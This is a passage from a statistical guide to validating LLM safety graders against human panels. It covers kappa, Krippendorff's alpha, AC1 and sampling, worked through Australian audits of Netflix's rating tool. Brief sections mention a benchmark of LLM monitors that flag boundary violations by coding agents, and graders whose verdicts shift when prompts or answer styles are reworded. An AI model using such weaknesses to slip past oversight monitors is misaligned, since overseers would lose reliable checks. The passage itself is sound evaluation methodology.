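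When panelists give scores, such as severity from 1 to 5, a pilot can show how many raters are needed. If two raters' scores correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters as *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people judge drawings by AI models, applied this formula to a pilot of 30 drawings with a target reliability of 0.75. The result was 12 raters for creativity and 8 for recognisability, so the benchmark collects 12 ratings for both.

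A small pilot with only two raters can give a very misleading estimate of how many raters the panel needs. If their scores on 30 items have a correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.66. Reaching a target reliability of 0.75 could then take anywhere from 2 raters to about 60. It is safer to have more people rate the pilot items and to plan from the lower end of the interval.

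The pilot items should also resemble the real ones. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning, reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when people judged items out of context, but 25 to 29 when they judged them in context. Safety judgements could need fewer raters in context, since the rest of a conversation sometimes makes it obvious whether a threat is a joke. Either way, a pilot on single messages is a poor guide to how many raters whole conversations need.

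The size of the rater pool matters as well as the number of ratings per item. If the same three people label everything, one strict person affects every reference label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' habits across items increased the number of raters needed. On one error measure, the best number rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset. DICES was designed to capture differences between people, so a panel with a clear policy should need far fewer. The study also found that giving separate batches to separate teams adds variation, which requires a larger budget to offset. It is better to draw each item's raters at random from one pool.

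The number of items determines the width of the confidence interval. This table gives 95% intervals for exact agreement between a grader and the reference labels. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual textbook formula in small samples.

| Items | Interval if agreement is 80% | Width | Interval if agreement is 90% | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 22 points | 79% to 96% | 17 points |
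| 100 | 71% to 87% | 16 points | 83% to 94% | 12 points |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 8 points | 87% to 93% | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 5 points | 88% to 92% | 4 points |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many items. If a company requires 85% agreement, a score of 90% on 400 items is enough to show that the grader meets the requirement, but 100 items are too few.

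The table assumes that the items are independent. Ten messages from one conversation give less information than ten messages from ten conversations. Repeated runs on the same item have the same problem. In *Qistas*, people code 270 of each system's responses to one class of items, but these responses come from only 45 items, each with three repetitions in each of two runs. The effective sample size for judging how a system would do on new items is much closer to 45 than to 270.

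Rare violations are a bigger problem. If 2% of messages break the policy, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 violations. A grader that catches 16 of them has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%. Searching for more violations to add to the sample can narrow the interval, but it can also easily produce a misleading error rate.

### Why Australia's checks do not give error rates

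The Australian Board and trained departmental staff check decisions made by the four approved classification tools and by accredited human classifiers. The Board can revoke a decision if it would have chosen a different rating, or if the consumer advice is misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate. The annual report gives the following counts for 2024–25. Percentages are shares of the decisions that were thoroughly checked or, for IARC, checked at all.

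| Source of decision | Decisions | Checks | Revocations | New rating | New advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 2,192 (47%) | 1,649 (36%) |
| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 10 (22%) | 22 (48%) |
| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 4 (21%) | 7 (37%) |
| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 5 (23%) | 2 (9%) |
| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 | 79 | 49 (62%) | 27 (34%) | 22 (28%) |

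The 70% figure is not an error rate for all of the Netflix tool's decisions, because doubts about a rating, complaints or media commentary can prompt a thorough check. The annual report acknowledges that the targeted IARC checks find more decisions to change than random selection would. The Netflix checks prove that at least 10 of 2,237 ratings (0.4%) needed changing. The true rate could be 1% or 20%, because 2,191 of the decisions had no thorough check.

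Amazon's tool looks more than twice as good as Netflix's when judged by revocations, but the three film tools are almost identical when judged by new ratings, at 21% to 23%. Nearly all the difference in revocations comes from consumer advice. The similar figures for new ratings don't show that the tools are equally accurate, because the samples are tiny and the Board may have had different reasons for checking each tool's titles.

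The table's 34% rate of new ratings for human classifiers covers only the 79 decisions that the Board examined thoroughly after a general check of all 2,958, so it doesn't show that they do worse than the film tools. If the general check caught every wrong rating, the classifiers' error rate was only 27 in 2,958, or 0.9%. These figures don't show how many wrong ratings the general check missed, but thorough checks of a random 100 of the other 2,879 decisions would help to estimate that. The pool also lacks some of the hardest cases, the borderline titles that accredited classifiers sent to the Board.

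The Board itself checked 84 IARC decisions, and in 83 cases issued a certificate to sell the game in physical form. It issues these certificates on application, so publishers' requests probably prompted most of the checks. The Board still revoked 66 of the 84 decisions (79%), which suggests that the high overall revocation rate doesn't come only from looking for suspicious content. This sample isn't random either, because games sold in shops are probably bigger and more complicated than the average phone game. In the previous year, the Board revoked only 27 of 55.

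Comparing years is also risky. Revocations of Netflix decisions went from 40 of 54 checks in 2023–24 to 32 of 46, which could reflect a better tool or a different choice of titles. Future counts of advice changes will also be hard to compare with earlier ones, because the Classification Board (2026) recently simplified its list of advice terms, removing genre themes and giving more prominence to subjects such as suicide and self-harm. A tool could therefore have more or fewer decisions revoked even if its advice stayed the same.

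The Classification Board could estimate the film tools' true error rate without a larger budget. The Department of Infrastructure's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* estimates 208 checks of film-tool decisions in 2025–26, costing A$220,430 in total, or about A$1,060 each. The film tools made 7,254 decisions in 2024–25. If the Board picked all 208 titles at random and about 80% kept their rating, the margin of error would be between five and six percentage points. With 104 random checks it would be about eight points, and the Board could spend the other half of the money on titles whose ratings look wrong. The Board's plan for 2026–27 lists inconsistent self-classification by industry as a risk, and random checks would show how big the problem is.

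### A random sample and a richer one

The main estimate of an LLM grader's performance should come from a random sample of the items it will handle. The tester should draw the sample from a whole week or month, because one afternoon may be full of posts about a single football match. The tester should also decide in advance how to count copies. If a spammer sends the same message ten thousand times, a random sample may contain dozens of copies, and the score will partly measure how the grader handles that one text. Counting each distinct text once avoids this, but the score then no longer reflects how often each text appears in real traffic.

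A second sample can contain a much higher share of violations than normal traffic, as long as the tester knows how likely each item was to be selected. Suppose a grader flags 5,000 messages in a week and passes 95,000. The tester takes a random 500 from each group, mixes them, and gives them to the panel without the grader's labels.

| | Grader flagged | Grader passed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the week | 5,000 | 95,000 |
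| Messages in the sample | 500 | 500 |
| Violations according to the panel | 400 | 10 |
| Messages that each sampled message represents | 10 | 190 |
| Estimated violations in the week | 4,000 | 1,900 |

In the raw sample, the grader caught 400 of 410 violations, or 98%. But each violation in the flagged group represents 10 messages, and each in the passed group represents 190. Over the whole week, the grader therefore caught an estimated 4,000 of 5,900 violations, or 68%. Exact agreement rises from 89% in the raw sample to 97% after weighting, because most messages are harmless and the grader correctly passes them.

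Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Ten violations in 500 passed messages are compatible with a true rate of 1.1% to 3.6%, which puts the share of violations caught between about 54% and 79%. A plain random sample of 1,000 messages would give a range about as wide. But the richer sample contains 410 violations to study instead of about 59, and it gives a much better estimate of how often the grader flags harmless messages. To narrow the range for missed violations, the tester should take more of the passed messages, especially those that users have reported or that a second classifier marks as suspicious. Those messages would form a third group with its own weight. The tester still has to sample the remaining passed messages, because weighting can't account for violations in a group that had no chance of selection.

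The tester should search separately for borderline cases, looking at successful appeals, posts on which two moderators disagreed, and items whose scores fall close to the grader's threshold. Results on these items should be reported separately, since a score of 65% on the hardest two hundred posts of the year is a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. Comparisons between graders can also be unfair if the tester fills the set with posts that one grader found difficult, because a second grader may do better on them without being better overall.

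## Calculating agreement, worked on an audit of Netflix's rating tool

Australia tested Netflix's classification tool on randomly chosen titles in a pilot and in a follow-up about a year later. Random selection makes these audits better evidence of the tool's accuracy than the targeted checks of 2024–25. Both audits are also small enough to work out the main agreement statistics by hand.

### The two audits

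Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) describes a pilot that ran in two phases from December 2016 to May 2018. In the first, staff checked 119 titles, most of them chosen to expose faults, and Netflix kept adjusting the tool in response. For the second, staff drew 127 titles at random from the 473 that the tool had rated in the last weeks of 2017. A fresh sample mattered because a tool tuned on one set of titles will usually do better on those titles than on others. The tool and the Board gave the same rating to 117 of the 127 titles. The tool rated five titles one step higher than the Board did and five one step lower.

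The minister approved the tool for ongoing use in October 2018. The communications department then randomly sampled 68 of the 2,027 decisions the tool had made that year, and excluded two because the Board had already classified them. Of the remaining 66, Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) counts 49 titles with the same rating, 13 that the tool rated one step higher and 4 that it rated one step lower.

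The official test in both audits was "broad consistency" with the Board's decision. A decision passed if the two ratings matched, or if the tool's rating was one step higher and the title was borderline. A rating below the Board's always failed, because it would not protect viewers adequately. The consumer advice also had to include a warning, from an agreed list, about something that was in the film.

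| | Pilot sample, late 2017 | Monitoring sample, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | 127 | 66 |
| Same rating | 117 (92%) | 49 (74%) |
| Tool one step higher | 5 (4%) | 13 (20%) |
| Tool one step lower | 5 (4%) | 4 (6%) |
| "Broadly consistent" | 118 (93%) | 59 (89%) |

Exact agreement fell by 18 percentage points, but the official score fell by only about four. Nearly all the new disagreements were ratings higher than the Board's, which pass the official test if the title is borderline. None of the 13 higher ratings failed for being too high. The only one that failed was *Chasing Perfection*, which the tool rated PG for mild violence although it contains no violence.

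The department therefore treated every higher rating as borderline. That is hard to accept for *Follow This: Part 2*, which the tool rated MA 15+ for strong drug use and strong coarse language and the Board rated M for mature themes. Allowing for borderline titles is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the Board had marked them before anyone compared the ratings.

The consumer advice matched much less often. The Board revoked 53 of the 66 decisions, 36 of them only because it wanted different advice. Some of these changes were trivial. For *Dukhtar*, the Board replaced "Violence Mature Themes" with "Mature themes and violence". For *Papa the Great*, the tool's and the Board's wordings differed in the same way, but the Board let the decision stand. A tester who picked the measure after seeing the results could report very different success rates for the same 66 decisions: 20% if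 every revocation counts as an error, 74% for exact ratings, 89% under the official test, or 94% if any rating at or one step above the Board's is acceptable.

### Why agreement fell

Australian Classification suggests that the smaller sample may explain the fall from 93% to 89%. A smaller sample makes a result less precise, but it doesn't push it down. Still, a difference that small could easily be chance. The fall in exact agreement is another matter. The usual test for two proportions is

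z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes, and p is the rate in both samples together. Here p is 166/193, or 86%, and z is 0.179/0.053, or about 3.4. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand pairs of samples.

Agreement dropped in every Board category, so a different mix of ratings doesn't explain the fall either. For G, it fell from 8 of 8 titles to 2 of 6, for PG from 30 of 34 to 11 of 17, for M from 49 of 50 to 30 of 34, and for MA 15+ from 30 of 35 to 6 of 9.

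But the audit procedure had changed. In the pilot, trained departmental assessors watched each film and recommended a rating. The Board then used their reports to decide whether the tool's decision matched its own, and could watch the film if it wished. In the 2018 audit, the Board watched every title. Board members who know the tool's rating and haven't seen the film may let a debatable rating stand, which would have raised the pilot's figure. Alternatively, the tool may have become worse, or the new titles may have been harder to rate. The department could have distinguished between these explanations by asking the Board to watch thirty of the pilot's titles and rate them without seeing the earlier results.

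### The cross-table

Australian Classification published percentages and a list of the 66 titles with both ratings. The table below shows how many times each pair of ratings appears in that list. The coefficients that follow are new calculations from the published lists, not official figures.

| Tool's rating | Board: G | Board: PG | Board: M | Board: MA 15+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
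| PG | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| M | 0 | 6 | 30 | 3 | 39 |
| MA 15+ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 34 | 9 | 66 |

The 49 matches are on the diagonal. The tool rated the 13 titles below the diagonal higher than the Board did, and the 4 above it lower.

A sign test can check whether the tool tends to rate higher or lower than the Board. It ignores the matches and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. That probability is about 0.05, which is moderate evidence that the tool rated higher than the Board. The pilot's disagreements split five to five, so they show no such tendency.

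The tool's tendency to rate higher than the Board is confined to the lower ratings. Among G, PG and M, the tool was higher ten times and lower once. At the line between M and MA 15+, where legal restrictions begin, it was higher three times and lower three times, so it gave only an M to three of the nine titles that the Board restricted. Across both audits, seven of the nine ratings that were too low were at this line. The numbers are small, but anyone responsible for the tool would want to look at those seven titles first. Common agreement coefficients don't show any of this, because they would be the same if the tool and the Board swapped ratings.

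### Cohen's kappa

A tool that rated every title M, regardless of its content, would have matched the Board on 34 of the 66 titles, or 52%. If the department had also accepted every rating one step too high, the same tool would have scored 77%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach if their ratings were unrelated but each used every category as often as it actually did:

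kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the 2018 audit, the tool rated 39 of 66 titles M and the Board rated 34 of 66 M. If the two were unrelated, both would choose M for (39/66) × (34/66), or 30.4%, of titles. The same calculation gives 0.3% for G, 6.2% for PG and 1.9% for MA 15+. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.388. Observed agreement is 49/66, or 0.742, so

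kappa = (0.742 − 0.388) / (1 − 0.388) = 0.58.

The tool that always chooses M would get a kappa of exactly 0, since its observed agreement and its chance agreement are both 34/66.

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) suggest in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that many people find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The tool and the Board disagreed on 26% of titles, and would have disagreed on 61% if their ratings had been unrelated. Actual disagreement was 42% of the chance level, and kappa is 1 minus that figure.

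A rough standard error for kappa is √(a(1 − a)/n) / (1 − c), where a is observed agreement, c is chance agreement and n is the number of items. Here it is 0.088, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.75. Sixty-six titles are enough to rule out chance-level agreement but not to measure agreement precisely. For the pilot, the same calculations give a kappa of 0.89, with an interval of 0.82 to 0.95.

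Chance agreement can be defined in other ways, which Vanbelle and colleagues explain by imagining raters who toss coins. In Cohen's definition, each rater has a biased coin that matches how often that rater chooses each category. In Scott's pi, an older coefficient, both raters share one coin that matches the average of their rates. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient gives every category the same probability. For the 2018 audit, Scott's pi is also 0.58 and Brennan–Prediger is 0.66.

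Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that researchers calculate chance agreement from an assumed model of how raters would behave without real agreement, and never observe it. Each coefficient uses a different model.

### Giving credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats a PG that should have been M and a G that should have been MA 15+ as equally bad. Weighted kappa assigns each kind of disagreement a weight and compares the observed total with the total expected by chance:

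weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed weight / average weight expected by chance).

A linear weight is the number of steps between the two ratings. A quadratic weight is the square of that number, so one step counts as 1, two steps as 4 and three steps as 9.

All 17 disagreements in 2018 were by one step, so the average observed weight is 17/66, or 0.258, with either linear or quadratic weights. Unrelated ratings would often be two or three steps apart, giving an average weight of 0.782 with linear weights and 1.157 with quadratic ones. Linear weighted kappa is therefore 0.67 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.78. The coefficient rises from 0.58 to 0.78 with no change in the ratings because quadratic weights make one-step errors small relative to the errors expected by chance.

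Both systems also assume that every step is equally important, which isn't true when only the last step brings a legal restriction. A tester can choose other weights. If the step from M to MA 15+ counts double, linear weighted kappa falls only slightly, to 0.66, because the extra weight also increases the disagreement expected by chance. The tester should choose the weights before seeing the results and base them on the harm each kind of error does.

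### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

To find the expected disagreement, the tester pools all the raters' labels and calculates how often two labels drawn without replacement would differ. The 2018 audit has 132 labels, two for each title, of which 8 are G, 33 PG, 73 M and 18 MA 15+. Two labels drawn from this pool would differ 61.4% of the time. The observed disagreement is 25.8%, so alpha for unordered categories is 1 − 0.258/0.614, or 0.58.

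For two raters with complete data, alpha adds little to kappa. It is more useful in other studies because it can handle any number of raters and categories, missing data, and ordered or numerical scales (*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, 2021). *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses it for LLM graders that give scores from 1 to 5. For ordered categories, the tester weights each disagreement by the distance between the two categories. In the standard ordinal version, this distance grows with the number of assigned labels that lie between them. This version gives an alpha of 0.78 for the 2018 audit.

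Kilem Gwet, a statistician, developed AC1 because he thought kappa overestimated how often raters agree by chance. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. Let *q* be the average share of labels in a category across the two raters. For K categories, chance agreement is the sum of *q*(1 − *q*) over all categories, divided by K − 1. In the 2018 audit, the four shares are 0.061, 0.250, 0.553 and 0.136. The sum is 0.609 and chance agreement is 0.203, so

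AC1 = (0.742 − 0.203) / (1 − 0.203) = 0.68.

AC1 depends on the number of categories, including unused ones. The tool could also assign R 18+, and did so for other titles in the same monitoring program. Counting R 18+ as a fifth category raises AC1 to 0.70, and counting Refused Classification as a sixth raises it to 0.71. Kappa and alpha stay the same. Brennan–Prediger also rises when categories are added. In AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, Gwet responds to this criticism by saying that adding dummy categories to raise a coefficient is malpractice, not a fault in the statistic. That is fair, but an honest tester may still be unsure whether to count a category that never came up, and should state which categories were counted.

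| Measure, 2018 audit | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.74 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | 0.58 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.67 |
| Gwet's AC1, four categories | 0.68 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.78 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.78 |

### When one label is rare

In the audit, kappa and AC1 differ by 0.10. They can differ much more when one label is very common, as "allowed" usually is in moderation. Suppose a grader and a panel label two sets of 100 posts and agree on 92 in each set.

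| | Ordinary traffic | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say allowed | 90 | 46 |
| Only the grader says violation | 4 | 4 |
| Only the panel says violation | 4 | 4 |
| Both say violation | 2 | 46 |
| Exact agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In ordinary traffic, the grader and the panel each call 94 posts allowed, so chance agreement under kappa is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. The observed agreement of 0.92 is only a little higher, so kappa is just 0.29. In the balanced set, chance agreement is 0.5, which leaves much more room for agreement above chance. The same exact agreement therefore gives a much lower kappa when the base rate is extreme, an effect statisticians call the prevalence paradox.

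Gwet argues that the low kappa is misleading. Kappa's chance term is calculated as if the two sets of labels were independent, but labels from competent raters are not. They agree on most harmless posts because both can see that the posts are harmless. In his model, raters know the answer for some items and guess with even odds on the others. Two raters can agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guesses, and then they agree half the time. The share of such items is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from the labels as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of violations. For ordinary traffic this gives 23%, and chance agreement is half of that, or 11%.

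Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that the high AC1 is the misleading figure. Gwet's term for chance agreement, 2*q*(1 − *q*), is also the rate at which two independent raters with the same labeling rates would *disagree*. As one label becomes more common, high agreement becomes easier to reach, yet AC1 rises for the same level of exact agreement. In one example, two raters each label 90% of items positive and never label the same item negative, which is the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

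The ordinary-traffic example has the same problem. If the grader and the panel each flagged six posts at random, they would agree on about 89% of posts and AC1 would be about 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the real labels. AC1 therefore barely distinguishes a grader that finds some of the panel's violations from one that flags posts at random. Gwet's estimate of guessing is also doubtful when the tester chooses the mix of items. It implies that guessing affects every post in the balanced set but only 23% of posts in ordinary traffic, although the raters might be equally competent in both.

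In practice, a few items can change kappa a great deal. Its 95% interval for ordinary traffic runs from about −0.07 to 0.65. If the panel had flagged one more of the posts that the grader flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42, but AC1 only from 0.91 to 0.92. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less between samples than several versions of kappa did. But AC1 is stable partly because it hardly reacts to the few posts that show whether a grader can find violations.

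For a safety grader, AC1 is usually the more misleading of the two when violations are rare. The clearest figures for this purpose are not chance-corrected at all. If *a* is the number of items that both raters flag, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them flags, then

positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).

In ordinary traffic, positive agreement is 4/12, or 33%, and negative agreement, the matching figure for allowed posts, is 96%. The grader and the panel therefore agree about allowed posts in ordinary traffic but mostly disagree about violations. In the balanced set, both figures are 92%.

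The Netflix audit is a similar case if the only question is whether a title should be MA 15+. The tool and the Board both chose MA 15+ for six titles, the tool alone chose it for three, the Board alone chose it for another three, and both chose a lower rating for 54. Exact agreement is 91%, kappa is 0.61 and AC1 is 0.88. Positive agreement, the figure a parent would care about, is 67%.

High exact agreement isn't a reason to dismiss a low kappa, though recent AI papers often treat a low kappa as a fault in the statistic. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests LLM graders that look for boundary violations by coding agents. One grader, Gemini-3-Flash, had kappas against human labels ranging from 0.85 down to −0.02. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the prevalence paradox, because some violations were very rare, and its researchers also read the graders' reasoning. But if a grader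 flags two of 100 items and the humans flag two others, kappa is −0.02 and exact agreement is 96%, even though the grader found none of the violations the humans found. A kappa this low may mean that the grader misses these violations, or that the test had too few of them to tell.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 where one of two annotators gave every instance the same label. Kappa is always 0 in that situation, for the same reason it was 0 for the tool that always chose M. The paper also reports high AC1 and exact agreement, and concludes that the annotators were consistently reliable. They rarely disagreed, but because one annotator never used the second label, the data can't show that the two would recognise the same errors.

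In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to a question about completeness in 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846 on the same answers. These figures imply exact agreement of about 88% and positive agreement of about 48%. A better description than either coefficient is that when one annotator said yes, another would agree roughly half the time, compared with 12% if the answers were unrelated.

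### Several raters and several labels

With more than two raters, Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between pairs of raters rather than agreement among all of them. For each item, the tester calculates the share of rater pairs who gave the same label, then averages this share over all items. To get chance agreement, the tester squares each label's share of all ratings and adds the squares. The rest of the formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

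Suppose three panelists label 100 posts. All three allow 70 posts and flag 15. Ten posts get one vote for violation and five get two. On a unanimous post, all three pairs of panelists agree, and on a split post, one pair in three does, so average pairwise agreement is (85 + 15/3)/100, or 0.90. Violations receive 65 of the 300 votes, or 21.7%, so chance agreement is 0.217² + 0.783², or 0.66. Fleiss' kappa is (0.90 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or 0.71.

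The tester shouldn't add an LLM grader to this calculation as a fourth rater. Three of the six pairs would then consist of two humans, and their agreement could hide a poor grader.

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it pools everyone's labels. It therefore works when different people rate different items, as long as each item has the same number of ratings. It also ignores the order of the categories. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had three people score a university chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. Fleiss' kappa was 0.519 and ordinal alpha was 0.687 on the same scores. Alpha was higher because the raters often split between adjacent scores, which it counts as smaller disagreements.

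Gwet, in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, shows that the variance formula commonly used for Fleiss' kappa, including in the statistics program SPSS, is not valid for constructing confidence intervals. A simple alternative is the bootstrap. The tester draws a new sample from the original one with replacement, taking whole items with all their ratings rather than individual ratings, and calculates the coefficient. The tester repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

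Items can also have several labels, as when a post breaks two rules or a film has four warnings in its consumer advice. For *The Untold Tales of Armistead Maupin*, Netflix's tool gave the warnings sex scenes, drug use, mature themes and coarse language. The Board chose coarse language, sexual references, drug use and nudity. Both lists include drug use and coarse language, while the other four warnings each appear in only one list.

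One way to score this is to count how often the two made the same choice across the list of possible warnings, including warnings that neither used. If the list had 20 terms, agreement would be 16/20, or 80%. If it had 40, agreement would be 90%, although nothing about the film had changed. Another way is to divide the number of shared warnings by the number that either side used, which gives 2/6, or 33%, however long the list is. This is the Jaccard index, and a tester can use it for the distance in Krippendorff's alpha.

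Menzner and Leidner show that a chance-corrected score over a whole list of labels is a weighted average of the scores for the individual labels. With a pooled chance term, like that of Fleiss' kappa, a label that nobody uses gets no weight. With AC1's chance term, an unused label gets full weight and counts as perfect agreement, so a long list of unused rules will raise the overall score. Agreement that a rule doesn't apply is still valuable if the raters checked it, as Menzner and Leidner say of engineers who leave boxes unticked on an aircraft inspection list. For a safety policy with many rules, the tester should publish the figures for each rule as well as the overall score. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which extends Fleiss' kappa to items in one or more categories, also advises checking each category's coefficient.

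### Words for the size of kappa

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide.

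On this scale, the Netflix tool's agreement with the Board in 2018 was "moderate" by ordinary kappa and "substantial" by weighted kappa, and the confidence interval for ordinary kappa includes values in both ranges. The gap is wider in the ordinary-traffic example, where the same labels show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke say nobody should apply the scale to AC1, because the scale was designed for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

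A small difference in kappa can also change its label. Farinas and colleagues compared an LLM grader with human raters on whether two versions of their chatbot kept to its source documents. They called a kappa of 0.400 for one version "moderate" and 0.389 for the other "fair", although the original scale puts both in "fair". Yet the grader and the humans gave identical scores to fewer answers from the "moderate" version (28 of 39) than from the "fair" one (29 of 39).

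A fixed scale also gives a coefficient the same adjective whatever the labels are for. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* gives the example of a coefficient of 0.70, which might be good enough for measuring recreational runners' heart rates after a race but could lead to both too much treatment and too little when monitoring a baby's heart rate during labour. Similarly, 0.70 might be good enough for a grader that sorts forum posts for later review but not for one that decides whether a suicidal user gets help. A tester who reports the coefficient, its interval and the table of counts can leave out the adjective.

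### Choosing a measure

Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main measure in advance and reporting it with exact agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly reports alpha, kappa for each pair of graders and exact agreement, because safety labels are often very unevenly distributed. This takes little extra work because free software such as irrCAC, a package for the statistics language R, calculates most of these coefficients from a cross-table or the raw labels.

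| Data | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa | Exact agreement and the cross-table |
| Two raters, ordered categories | Weighted kappa, with weights chosen in advance | Numbers of ratings too high and too low |
| Several raters, equal numbers of ratings, unordered labels | Fleiss' kappa | Share of unanimous items |
| Several raters, with missing labels or ordered categories | Krippendorff's alpha, with a distance that suits the scale | Number of ratings per item |
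| Two labels, one of them rare | Positive and negative agreement | Kappa with its interval, and AC1 as a second coefficient |
| Several labels per item | Agreement for each label | Alpha with Jaccard distance, and the length of the label list |

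## Testing an LLM grader against the panel

Whichever measure the tester chooses, they need to compare the grader's result with a human figure calculated from the same items in the same way. A kappa of 0.65 between a grader and a panelist would be excellent if two panelists reached only 0.60 with each other, and poor if they reached 0.90. Getting the human figure right is the hardest part of the test, but the tester has to make a few decisions about the grader first.

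### Freezing the grader

Before seeing any results, the tester should write down the dated model version, the full prompt, the policy text, the settings and any threshold. The date matters because a provider may update a model without changing its name. The tester should also record what happens when the grader refuses to label an item or returns an answer that the software can't read. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an LLM grader to check whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. For four new chatbots, they could not read the grader's output on 674 of 12,588 checks, and graded those again with a different prompt. For testing purposes, changing the prompt makes it a different grader, so about 5% of the verdicts on these chatbots came from a second grader.

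Most testers try several prompts before choosing one, and the items they use to choose can't also be in the test. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 80%, their errors are independent, and the tester tries them all on the same 100 items. The best of the twenty would score about 87% by luck alone. Prompts for the same model usually fail on many of the same items, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still makes the grader look better than it is. The test must also exclude any examples that appear in the prompt, near-copies of them, and other messages from the same conversations.

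### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and restyled answers

An LLM can give different labels to the same item on different runs. To measure this, the tester can run the frozen grader five times on every item and calculate how often pairs of runs agree. If they agree on 90% of items, the grader's accuracy can't exceed 95%, by the same formula used for two human raters. The tester can then compare the grader's consistency with the panelists', using the panelists' repeat labels.

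If the grader will run once per item in real use, the main result should be the average over single runs. Reporting the best of five runs is another way of picking a winner by luck. Taking the majority of five runs is fine, as long as the company will also run the grader five times per item in real use.

A grader can give consistent labels from run to run and still change them when its instructions are reworded. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to sort about 2.46 million chatbot responses into six types, such as compliance and refusal. The model labelled each response once under each of three wordings of the same instructions. The mean kappa between two wordings was 0.747, and 75% of responses got the same label under all three.

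A tester can do the same with the policy by having someone rewrite it without changing any rule, then counting how many verdicts change. It is just as important to reverse a rule and check that verdicts on the items it covers do change. *LPG* found guard models whose verdicts stayed the same.

The style of an answer may also affect the grader's verdict. To test this, the tester can rewrite a hundred chatbot answers to be longer, more polite or more neatly formatted, without changing their substance. Panelists who don't know which version is the original should confirm that both versions of each answer deserve the same label. If the grader then gives the two versions different verdicts, at least one is wrong.

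Rewording the user's question is a different experiment, because the chatbot then writes a new answer. Huang and colleagues reworded each of 18 questions in three ways and compared the verdicts on six chatbots' answers. The verdict changed in 71 of 324 comparisons, or 22%, with almost equal numbers in each direction. Some of those changes must be correct, since a new answer may break a rule that the old one followed. The chatbots also answered with some randomness, so even an unchanged question could have produced a different verdict. The 22% helps show how stable a chatbot's score is, but it isn't the grader's error rate.

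### Why a majority vote flatters the grader

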